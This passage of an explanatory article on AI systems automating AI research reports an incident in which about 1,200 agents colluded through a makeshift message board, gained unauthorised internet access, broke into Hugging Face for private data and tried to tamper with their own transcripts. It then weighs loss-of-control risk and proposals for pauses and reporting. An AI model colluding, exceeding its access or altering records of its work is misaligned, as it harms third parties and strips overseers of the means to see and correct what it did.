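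An incident at OpenAI suggests why AI reviewers may not be enough. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on tests of hacking ability but coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their work. Transcripts are one of the main ways to find out what an agent did, and under full automation, agents like these would build the systems that record and check what agents do.

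Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future. Models with good intentions and enough research taste might find better ways to keep AI safe, or stop development if they couldn't. Alternatively, the rare faults in today's models might become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people might not be able to tell which was happening.

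Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Chan and colleagues propose a more modest first step, requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how they supervise it. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI, which would help estimate *r*. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI for research.
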